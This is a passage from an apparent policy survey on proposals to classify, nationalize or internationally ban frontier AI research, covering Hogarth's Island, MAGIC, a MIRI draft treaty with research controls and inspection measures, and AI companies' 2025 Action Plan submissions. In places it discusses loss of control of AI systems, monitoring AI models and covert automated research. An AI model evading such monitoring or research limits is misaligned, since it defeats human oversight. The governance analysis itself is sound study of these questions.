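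On the hardest points, though, they mostly list questions, such as how many people must approve a major decision, what counts as major, and how to remove a leader whom a foreign power has compromised. They also admit that secrecy conflicts with oversight, because the project can keep its secrets only if the group in charge stays small. The nuclear comparison is of limited help here. A launch officer chooses a target and whether to fire, while someone in charge of a general AI can ask it for almost anything, so an overseer has far more to check.

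Harris and Harris concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to lead, because it knows supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run the work from day to day. The department would supervise security, control and the chain of command, and the labs would do the research.

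Harris and Harris's plan combines very strict state secrecy with a large private stake. They favored private investment partly because of the cost, citing a forecast that the big cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to pay most of the cost, but Harris and Harris thought private investors would have to, in return for profits from any model that the project could sell safely. Public money would go to the parts that investors have little reason to fund, chiefly security and oversight.

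### Army bases and sabotage

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had also chaired the government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had predicted something similar in 2024. He told the magazine Noema, in an interview quoted by Data Center Dynamics, that the United States and China would each end up with a few extremely powerful computers that could invent things on their own. He said neither government would want its competitors to have them, or its own citizens to use them without permission. He expected the computers to sit on army bases with their own nuclear power, "surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns", as TechSpot also reported.

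In March 2025 Schmidt, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues against an American Manhattan Project for AI. This does not quite contradict Schmidt's earlier forecast that both countries would have guarded computers, because they opposed an attempt by one country to reach superintelligence first and dominate the other.

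Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine the commission's project as a desert compound full of AI chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. China could watch it by satellite. Chinese leaders would expect the Americans either to succeed and dictate terms or to lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They couldn't accept either outcome, so they would sabotage or attack the compound before the project was finished. The three prefer a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that nobody could assume either country would have a substantial lead.

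Harris and Harris agree with them about the facts. Everyone they asked thought the project's energy use would make it impossible to hide, and they expected China to try to disrupt it. Yet they answer that China would have just as much reason to sabotage a private company on the verge of superintelligence. This is a fair point, since a superintelligence would endanger China whoever owned it. But their own plan includes attacks on Chinese AI projects from the outset, which would give Beijing a reason to retaliate long before any superintelligence was ready.

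The deterrence plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* has its own weakness, because it relies on each side being able to damage the other's work by fairly limited means, such as hacking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if both sides made their projects very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Gladstone's proposals would move the United States in this direction, since better protection against theft would leave a worried rival more reliant on force.

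### State secrets without a national project

One reader of the Gladstone study took its findings on security and left the national project aside. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an August essay for the site War on the Rocks, wrote that a full Manhattan Project "may not be necessary". He is a political scientist who has written books on the harms of excessive government secrecy. He argued all the same that the Trump administration's new AI Action Plan regulated too lightly, and that companies could not be expected to defend themselves against a state's spies. His answer was to make the rules stricter as models became more dangerous:

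| Risk of the model | Openness | Secrecy and security |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minimal public disclosure | None required |
| Intermediate | Mandatory transparency and safety evaluations | State-enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms |
| High | Not specified | Models and the methods for building them become state secrets; government-audited data centers; cleared staff |

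A White House task force of executives, scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between the levels. It would consider how far a model could act and plan by itself, whether it kept its goals under attack, and how easily someone could put it to military use.

Arnold's plan would put private research under state secrecy but leave the companies in private hands, so it is closer to Mark and Scher's proposal than to Aschenbrenner's. It would probably need a new law, because the current order on classification does not cover privately funded research. Much would depend on the thresholds, which he left to the task force. Planning ability and military usefulness are common in leading commercial models, so if the task force set the thresholds low, the top level would include products that companies already sell to the public.

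In the meantime, Arnold supported a far milder bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. It would direct the NSA's AI Security Center to write a playbook on protecting highly sensitive AI systems.

### What the Genesis Mission kept secret

The Trump administration liked to compare AI to the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had spoken of AI as a second Manhattan Project since early 2025, and when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order that November, he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the original.

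The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and to use it on problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 such problems and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Unlike the commission's plan, the order does not include AGI among its goals. Trump also did not grant the multiyear contracting powers or the DX rating that the commission had requested, and all the work depends on money that Congress has already made available.

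The order requires the platform to follow existing classification rules and creates no new category of secret information. Outside partners that use federal data, models or computers must follow the same rules, as well as privacy and export-control law, and the department must vet anyone who wants access. A company that joins therefore accepts government security requirements for its work on the platform. The order does not classify the models or research that the company keeps in its own labs, or require clearances for staff who work only there.

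Trump asked for openness in some respects. He told the department to set clear policies for licensing and selling inventions, and to protect partners' trade secrets, which belong to the companies, not the state. The department's annual report to him must cover scientific publications and student participation, and his science adviser is to look for opportunities to work with researchers abroad.

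## Proposals for public ownership, with and without secrecy

The Genesis Mission left AI companies in charge of their own models and research. Since 2023, several writers have argued that governments should take over one or both. They disagree about how much outsiders should be able to see, mostly because they worry about different things. Those who fear that AI will escape human control tend to want a sealed facility, while those who object to private power over AI tend to want the work done in the open.

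### Hogarth's island

Ian Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic when he wrote *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* for the Financial Times in April 2023. At a dinner in London, an AI researcher had told him that AGI was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth was angry that a few companies could make decisions affecting everyone on Earth without democratic oversight. While researching a 2021 report, he had also found that fewer than 100 people at the main labs worked on giving AI systems goals that match human values.

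Hogarth wanted governments to regulate narrow, useful AI systems as they regulate new drugs, and to place controls on "God-like" AI, his name for superintelligence, like those on experiments that alter dangerous viruses. Scientists trying to build it would work on "The Island", an air-gapped site with the best security humans can build. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and a system could leave the Island for commercial use only if it was provably safe.

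Hogarth offered the Island as a thought experiment. An intergovernmental organization would run the research without a profit motive, and he said he would support a practical plan to turn the labs into something like CERN. But CERN is open, so it is an odd model for a sealed site, and Hogarth did not say what the Island's scientists could publish or who would inspect their work. The site seems to be sealed at least as much to contain a dangerous system as to keep spies out. In the same essay, he complained that governments and academics had no oversight of the labs' unfiltered models, and he urged officials to question AI executives under oath. This suggests he would have wanted outside inspectors on the Island.

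Within months Hogarth was running a British government taskforce on AI safety. He acknowledged to Time, in its profile *Ian Hogarth*, that Britain could not compete with companies spending $100 million on a single training run, so the taskforce would do safety research, which costs much less. It owned no frontier model and had to ask the companies for access. Time could not establish whether they had granted it.

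### One institution for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed a similar idea in much more detail that October in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They proposed a treaty to create the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They argued that inspecting a finished model would be too late, because a model can become dangerous during training. Someone would therefore have to monitor the training and be able to stop it, which they thought required a single, tightly controlled developer.

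Member states would ban all other training runs above a certain size. The three suggested a limit of 10^24 calculations, about what the largest model of 2022 needed, by Hogarth's figures. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, since they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, could continue. MAGIC would first try to match existing models with ones it could prove safe, and would stop if it failed.

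The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and would have no internet connection. Scientists would work in separate teams, accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for disclosing classified information. They could not work on similar projects after leaving. *Taking control* (2023), a follow-up that Miotti co-wrote, adds security clearances.

MAGIC would also vet its research before sharing it with outsiders, including researchers from member states, because a discovery made for safety can also be an algorithmic insight that a rival would want to steal. For example, its scientists might find a way to get the same performance from a much smaller model, which would be easier to understand and control. Applying that method to the largest models might produce a far more powerful system.

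This secrecy fits badly with the "democratic oversight" that *Taking control* promises. Member governments might not see the most important results of the project they support, and their voters would see even less. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries makes secrets harder to keep. They suggest that many countries join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. A government outside that smaller group would have to trust the others not to build a weapon, and neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept that position.

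The three acknowledge that centralizing safety research and suppressing its results could slow that research, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten labs instead of one site. They also expect to lower the computing limit as techniques improve. At the pace of improvement Aschenbrenner estimated, the limit would have to fall roughly tenfold every two years to keep banning the same models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a project run by one government, warns that a careless or badly secured project could harm national security more than leaving things as they are.

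### Jennings and the Atomic Energy Commission

Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, wanted the US government to act alone. He argued for this in *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, published in Politico in August 2023 and reprinted by Portside. In 2014 his company's image-recognition program compared a boy's photo with 14,000 faces and picked out the boy's father as one of the closest matches. Nobody had taught it to look for family resemblance, and neither Jennings nor the engineer who wrote the algorithm could explain how it made the match. Jennings expected far more powerful systems to surprise people in dangerous ways, such as disrupting power supplies or financial markets. He did not want executives who answer to a few billionaire shareholders to control such systems. He also thought the public had a stake in them because taxpayers had funded AI research for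 seven decades.

Under Jennings's plan, the president would take control of the most advanced models and put them under a "Humane AI Commission" run by AI experts and kept as nonpartisan as possible. Jennings had in mind the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which President Truman created in 1946. The AEC owned nuclear technology but left most of the work to contractors, according to the Boston Review essay *To whom does the world belong* (2024). Public ownership of this kind would leave companies plenty of work, somewhat as Aschenbrenner's joint venture would.

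Jennings cared more about who controls AI than about who may know about it. He called transparency "overrated" because he had seen all of his own program's code and data and still could not explain what it did, but he still wanted companies to disclose how they collect data and use AI. His argument overlooks that openness lets outsiders test a model for dangerous behavior even if they don't understand how it works. A government that closely copied the AEC would probably impose much more secrecy than Jennings asked for, since the AEC also administered the born-secret rule.

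He was one of the first people to call for nationalization, but by June 2026 he no longer wanted the government to operate AI companies. He told Ufberg, in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, that companies should keep building and owning their models, and that experts should review the most powerful ones before release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new medicines. In 2023 he had objected that FDA-style approval would hurt small companies. Limiting review to the most powerful models largely answers that objection.

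### Public labs with open models

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders moved in the opposite direction on June 8, 2026, when they proposed a "public option" in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, in which public institutions would build their own AI models to compete with private ones. At that point they did not want to seize anyone's company. They were also wary of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the largest AI companies, because a government that profits from AI shares has a reason to protect their price. They pointed to Norway, where they think the state's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change.

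Two months later, Schneier and Sanders went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, arguing that the government should take over the companies if investors gave up on them, because so many people find their products useful. They doubted that either company would ever make a lasting profit, since a frontier model costs a great deal to train, loses its value within months and competes with free models that are only slightly worse.

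The two propose splitting each company. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, while its data centers would become locally or regionally owned public utilities with regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers' pay would be similar to civil service pay.

Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to be "open, transparent and responsive" to the public. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public researchers built with licensed data on a public supercomputer. It doesn't seriously compete with the latest American models on performance, but it is much more transparent. They would also drop the pursuit of AGI, which they consider fanciful and antisocial, so they see little in the labs' work that a state would need to keep secret. Aschenbrenner would regard this openness as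 giving the labs' best work to China.

Schneier and Sanders offer no rule for when a public lab should publish a model and when it should hold it back. A lab would face that choice even without superintelligence if it built something like Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Calling the new bodies national laboratories does not settle the question, because Los Alamos is a national laboratory and does highly secret work. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, also notes that contractors run Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, so civil-service pay would depart from how these labs employ people.

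The AI companies have not failed so far, and Anthropic is going public. Some readers of Schneier's blog replied that if the companies did fail, someone would buy their assets, and one predicted that the current administration would use nationalized labs for authoritarian control.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published on November 2, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes confiscating AI labs without waiting for a crash or paying their owners. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, and complains that the public cannot see into the labs to tell whether they are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. He would use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct private industry for national security.

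A year earlier, in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman had been franker about the obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman's seizure of the steel industry, and in 1953 Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman suggested coming close to nationalization through very low contract prices, receivership and military control of data centers. Military control seems unlikely to give the public the view of AI that he says it lacks.

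### The case that public ownership would stifle innovation

James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, replied to the early proposals in *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (The Hill, 2023). He used the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning. By his account, it put weapons ahead of electricity, tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, and damaged nuclear power's reputation so badly that the government scrapped the agency in the 1970s. Public distrust lasted, and the United States has closed more nuclear plants than it has opened since 1990.

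Erwin's argument is a strong reply to Jennings, who held up the AEC as a model. But his evidence is mostly about pollution and dishonesty, and he gives no support for his claim that nuclear electricity could have become almost free. The National Interest (2025) gives a more favorable account of the same history. In 1954 Congress let private companies commercialize nuclear technology under federal oversight, and it says this helped the United States innovate and lead for generations. If so, the AEC's record after 1954 supports regulated private development, which is roughly what Jennings now wants, more than full state ownership.

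Erwin's second example is ARPANET, the Defense Department network that preceded the internet. Only certain organizations with defense contracts could join, so excluded academics and businesses built their own networks, and he thinks government control delayed the internet by as much as 17 years. But the government also built the first network, and the harm he describes came from excluding people. The example is therefore evidence against the Island and MAGIC, which would not even let outsiders build alternatives, but only weak evidence against a public lab that publishes its models. Hausenloy and colleagues could also reply that their plan is meant to slow advanced AI.

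Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a broader attack on June 8, 2026, two months before Schneier and Sanders called for nationalization. He was responding to Senator Sanders and to reports of federal "partnerships" with AI companies. He argues that officials would choose which companies and techniques deserved support, and that companies would compete for political favor. He cites the precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to reform the board, concluded that it served the airlines so faithfully that only abolishing it would help passengers.

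Thierer and the two authors largely agree about public stakes, since the two authors' warning about Norway is also a warning about capture. Their August plan avoids part of the problem because a public laboratory has no share price to protect. The plan also starts from the collapse of the companies, where Thierer's praise of competition is less relevant, though a private buyer might still step in. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) gave critics of public stakes a different answer that July, arguing that executives who predict their products will ruin millions of livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. That argument addresses fairness to shareholders, but not Thierer's worry about how officials would behave.

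His point about free speech is harder for Schneier and Sanders to answer. They want models "aligned to democratic values", and under their plan, people accountable to politicians would decide what those values are. Open models and any remaining private competitors would make abuse easier to detect and escape, but many people would still get their information from a government chatbot.

The same objection applies much more strongly to MAGIC, which would have a monopoly and keep its research secret. But Thierer does not address the fear behind the proposal. He recommends broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, and trusts competition to keep AI useful and free. Hogarth and MAGIC's proponents see that competition as the main source of the danger, because they believe it pushes companies to build systems they cannot control.

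## Proposals to classify AI research in order to prevent superintelligence

Under Hogarth's plan and the MAGIC proposal, one guarded institution would keep working toward superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, want everyone, including governments, to stop. They think nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals compatible with human survival, and that building one soon would probably lead to human extinction. Aschenbrenner wanted to hide algorithmic insights from China so that the United States would build superintelligence first, whereas the MIRI researchers would prefer that nobody discover the most dangerous insights, perhaps for decades.

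The main tool in these proposals is a limit on the size of training runs, as in MAGIC. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide ban on runs of more than 10^24 calculations, while runs below 10^22 would need no approval. Like MAGIC's limit, these thresholds would become less effective as techniques improved. If techniques improved threefold each year, as the paper assumes, a run of 10^22 calculations could match one of today's 10^24 runs in a little over four years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that some estimates of this pace are as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten that time to little more than one year.

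Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. Another discovery of that kind could come with little warning. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold back AI development for more than a few months.

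### From an open question to a draft law

In May 2025 the group had no worked-out plan for restricting research. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed about 400 questions about how the world might respond to advanced AI. They strongly favored building and eventually using an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development everywhere. They considered an American national project unacceptably dangerous.

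They were much more tentative about algorithmic insights. They wrote that governments and developers "may need to restrict what information can be published", but mostly asked questions, such as which legal precedents apply, how much SCIF rules slow research down, and what anyone can do about an insight that is already public. They left open who would make the rules and how to punish offenders. They also asked whether tight security at AI companies might do harm by hiding the work from other countries. Such secrecy is a difficulty for their position, because countries that agree to a halt have to convince one another that they have stopped.

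Two months later, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) listed more specific measures that a halt might require. These include banning particular lines of research on algorithms, monitoring the computers and activities of AI researchers, and adding a rule that AI models must not speed up AI research to the documents that set out how the models should behave.

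That September, Mark and Scher outlined a way to classify private AI research in the United States. Researchers could publish such work only after the government had declassified it, and anyone who published it earlier would face penalties like those for leaking other secrets. A separate licensing system would control the release of models. Mark and Scher use these policies as examples in an analysis of American law and write that they do not "specifically endorse prioritizing" them.

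This proposal gives more mixed reasons for classification than the other MIRI texts do. It aims to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors and to prevent a superintelligence that nobody can control, but it adds that classification would help the United States stay ahead of its rivals. A law written to prevent those dangers could easily end up serving the competition with rivals. For example, an agency might classify a technique and keep it from China, but let cleared American companies go on using it to build superintelligence.

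Mark and Scher expect courts to treat classification of private research as a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publishing the research threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from printing a classified Defense Department study. The judge in the *Progressive* case accepted a restraint on an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI. They think the First Amendment clearly protects academic research and probably protects commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. Congress would also have to authorize classification.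 Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance, and no agency has that authority over AI research. The Defense Production Act would be a weak substitute, because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defense.

The two therefore advise lawmakers to avoid blanket bans on research and focus on dangers that meet the 1971 test. They also admit that enforcement would be harder than for nuclear secrets, since a person can share AI research, and even start developing AI, from a home computer. Prosecution is also difficult because proving in open court that someone leaked a secret can mean revealing more of it.

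### Article VIII

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement two months later. They endorse it, though they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and describe many of their numbers as guesses. They accept that the political will to sign it does not yet exist. They argue that research restrictions are necessary because, if governments limit only computing power, better algorithms will keep making AI more capable.

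The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system from day to day. Its Research Controls division would interpret the rules on research and would include a representative from every member country.

Article VIII restricts research of four kinds:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would make it significantly more capable, or dramatically cut the computing power it needs
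- ways to spread a training run over unmonitored sites or otherwise evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities. The division classifies all research on the list as either "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", which must stop. Member countries may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it.

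This goes further than the born-secret rule, which still lets cleared scientists design warheads for the government, because no clearance would let anyone do prohibited AI research. The agreement does not nationalize AI companies. They could keep selling their existing models, but they could no longer do the research on which they compete.

Suppose that a researcher at an American company is training a model to read X-rays and stumbles on a method that cuts the computing power needed to train any large model by nine-tenths. Under the agreement, the following would happen:

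1. Her project was legal because it concerned one application. The finding is restricted, because it works for general-purpose AI and saves a great deal of computing power. It fits the definition as soon as she makes it, before any official has seen it.
2. She reports it through a secure channel for "inadvertent discoveries", which Article IX requires each country to set up. The American agency in charge shares the report with the Research Controls division.
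3. The division decides whether the work is controlled or prohibited. A tenfold saving would almost certainly put it in the prohibited group. She can ask the division to clarify or move the boundary. If the existing categories somehow miss her method and the matter is urgent, the Technical Body's director-general can change them immediately for 30 days. After that, the change lapses unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it.
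4. If the division prohibits the work, she has to stop, and she cannot publish the method, teach it or share it with colleagues. If it rules that the work is controlled, she can continue while the government monitors her and the division reviews what she does.
5. Her company cannot use the method in any training run above 10^22 calculations, because American and Chinese inspectors check the code for such runs against a list of approved techniques. Smaller runs need no approval, so there the ban depends on the company's honesty or on someone reporting it. The Technical Body could also propose lowering the limits on training tenfold, in case others find the method.
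6. Officials may interview her from time to time and keep track of where she works. She still knows the method.

A researcher who continued banned work in the United States would face penalties under American law. Scher and colleagues would let each country set its own penalties but say they may need to be severe. They also suggest that governments consider widening the definition of crimes against humanity to include a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence.

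The second step could reveal how her discovery works to the United States and China, the two governments best able to exploit it. Under Article X, the Technical Body gives both governments all the information it receives. A report need not describe the method in full, but the division would need enough detail to judge it and to recognize it in somebody else's code. If the agreement collapsed, each government would have a collection of banned methods ready to use. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead, because they think a race would be worse.

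The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the advice to avoid blanket bans, because Article VIII covers whole areas of research, and many findings in them would pose no immediate danger by themselves. A treaty would not remove the problem, since American courts would still apply the First Amendment to any law that carried it out. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the export rules that restricted private work on encryption until 1996, but they note that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure. The export rules illustrate this limit, because encryption spread around the world despite them.

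### How inspectors would check

A ban of this kind does little for either side if the other can violate it undetected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help governments detect or prevent violations. Scher takes no position on exactly which research to ban and warns that some of the measures might turn out to be undesirable. An international verification body would do much of the checking, with help from national intelligence agencies.

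Useful research is hard to monitor because a lot of it needs little equipment. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. A small team could therefore do much of this work without owning enough chips to be monitored.

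Turning a discovery into a better frontier model is harder to hide. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them on more chips. If inspectors watch the big data centers and review the code that runs there, a secret team can find a new method but cannot easily use it at full scale. Scher considers this code review one of the most valuable measures on the list.

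At companies known to have the necessary skills, inspectors could require researchers to register their plans and submit results before publication. AI systems could scan the companies' code for banned work and alert a human only when they found something suspicious. High-risk researchers might also have to work in SCIFs to stop them from secretly doing banned work, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted SCIFs to stop secrets from getting out.

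Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find covert projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower's family might also need asylum.

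Secret data centers, especially government ones, remain the hardest problem. Barnett points out that a state may refuse to let inspectors into its classified AI programs whether or not it is breaking the rules, so other states cannot tell whether it is complying. This is probably the sharpest conflict between the MIRI position and the plans for a national project, because the guarded sites that Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI wanted would make a later halt harder to verify, even if their owners sincerely agreed to stop.

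Automated research would make covert projects even harder to detect. Once AI systems can do most AI research, a covert project will need only chips and a capable model, and there will be fewer people to interview or to blow the whistle. Scher sees an advantage in that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But the systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware.

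Scher is still unsure how well these measures would work, and warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues had answered a similar worry about authoritarianism by arguing that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more. That may be true, but it does little to address the risk that governments would use the rules against their own scientists.

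### Vague categories and repeated discoveries

Critics of such schemes can object that ideas are hard to define. Officials can count chips or calculations, but Article VIII depends on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", and nobody may know how much a technique helps until someone has tried it on a large model. Scher and colleagues propose a standing body, the Research Controls division, to answer researchers' questions and redraw the categories as the field changes, much as US officials do with nuclear secrets. This would keep the rules up to date, but a project that was legal when it began could become a crime halfway through. Registering plans in advance would help somewhat, though Scher concedes that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

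A second objection is that others will make the same discovery. If the X-ray researcher keeps quiet, another team may find her method a year later, and secrecy will only have delayed it. Scher largely agrees that secrecy alone is not enough. If companies stopped publishing and leaking their methods, covert projects would start further behind, but nobody could be sure that they had not later caught up.

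Scher and colleagues want far fewer people to do this research. Article VIII of their proposal would ban conducting it as well as publishing it, and they argue that most researchers would comply because they want to obey the law and keep a paid job. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Scher guesses that a credible ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If research fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold saving in computing power, which now takes about four years to achieve, would take about forty.

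That is probably too hopeful. The people who carried on would include the most determined, perhaps some with government backing, and AI systems could replace many of those who quit. How long a ban could delay progress also depends on how often separate teams discover the same technique. Plan A, another proposal for slowing AI down, calls for open research instead. Still, banning the search for new techniques would limit rediscovery better than banning only their publication, because it reduces the number of people who might make the discovery again.

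Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that a pact between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. By these figures, an American law classifying AI research, like the one Mark and Scher examine, could do little to prevent superintelligence unless other countries joined.

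## What AI companies asked for in 2025, and what the AI Action Plan adopted

A law classifying AI research would most affect the few companies that do most of that research. In early 2025, these companies had a good opportunity to tell the new Trump administration what they wanted. President Trump ordered a national AI plan on January 23, and on February 6 his science office asked the public for suggestions by March 15. The White House (2025) published the replies in April, and NITRD's *Comments Received*, the archive kept by the federal office that collected them, holds 10,068.

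These are lobbying documents, and officials had already hinted at what they wanted to hear. They had asked how to sustain American dominance in AI without burdening companies unnecessarily. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Vice President Vance had just told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But the companies didn't propose secrecy, which is informative because an administration so worried about China might well have welcomed it.

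### No large company is known to have asked for classification

OpenAI (2025), Anthropic (2025) and, more briefly, Google (2025) asked for help protecting their work from spies. None of the three asked the government to classify model weights or research, or to take over their companies. Published accounts of the submissions from Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz mention no such request.

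| Company | Asked for classification? | What it wanted | In its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Secret intelligence about threats, faster clearances, voluntary testing | "tools and classified threat intelligence" |
| Anthropic | No | Channels to intelligence agencies, faster clearances, security standards, export limits on certain weights | "Expedite security clearances for industry professionals" |
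| Google | No | Threat sharing, voluntary testing, lighter export rules | "Expanded threat sharing with industry" |
| Meta | None reported | Freedom to publish weights | Export controls on open models "would take the U.S. out of that race" |
| Microsoft | None reported | Electricity, public data, AI for defense and cybersecurity | No wording reported |
| Andreessen Horowitz | None reported | Support for open models, federal lead on regulation | No "onerous" restrictions |

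Anthropic shared much of Aschenbrenner's outlook. In its submission, the company said it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and it wanted the government to treat the technology as "a critical national asset". It also warned that the theft of a single frontier model could badly damage chip export controls, because the thief would get a model built with the computing power that the controls were meant to deny.

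Anthropic wanted the government to help guard its work without deciding who could know about it. It asked for classified and unclassified channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to warn each other of threats, and for NIST to write new physical and computer security standards for the data centers that train and run models. It also wanted export controls on certain model weights, which would let the government stop a company from sending them to a foreign buyer without requiring the company's engineers to have clearances to work on them.

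Anthropic asked the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study what extra security might suit "highly agentic models", meaning those that act at length on their own. It also thought the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence later showed that AI posed them.

OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" arrangement run by the Commerce Department. Companies would tell the government about new capabilities and risks, and could test models on secure federal premises. In return they would get threat intelligence, easier access to government contracts, and protection from state AI laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year. It was lukewarm about restricting weights, writing that "Controls on model weights—if any" should balance protecting American technology against the need to spread American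 models abroad.

OpenAI wanted to do classified work. It asked for faster facility clearances, which let a company handle government secrets at its own sites and could take a year or more to obtain. It also suggested using classified data to build special models for tasks such as nuclear work. The secrecy would cover the government's data and projects, but not OpenAI's ordinary research and products.

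Like the US-China commission, OpenAI wanted the government to use its power to put some orders ahead of others, but it wanted priority for gas turbines, transformers and other power equipment for data centers. It also supported a sovereign wealth fund and government purchase guarantees to help pay for construction. OpenAI did not offer public control in exchange for this public money.

Google wanted to make it easier for national security agencies to use commercial, unclassified storage and computing. It also urged Washington to oppose disclosure rules that would reveal companies' trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards, which would leave Google free to decide whether to share that information.

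Platformer reported that Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open models, arguing that if the United States restricted them, the world would build on Chinese ones. The submission did not mention that researchers had used Llama, Meta's own open model, to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta also wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and considered them more secure, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*.

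By the same account, Microsoft mostly wanted a better electric grid, access to government data and training for workers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members included Microsoft, Amazon and four of the companies above, asked for continued federal investment in the science of AI security and safety.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had complained that Biden officials talked of classifying AI mathematics. The firm wrote on behalf of start-ups, which *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) called "Little Tech". Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* reports that the firm wanted rules aimed at actual harms and federal support for open models.

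The companies had commercial reasons to avoid classification, because they would have lost customers and foreign staff. Their silence is therefore weak evidence about whether classification would be good policy. It does show that when they told Washington their work was a target for spies, they were asking for protection, not government control over disclosure.

### The submissions that wanted more

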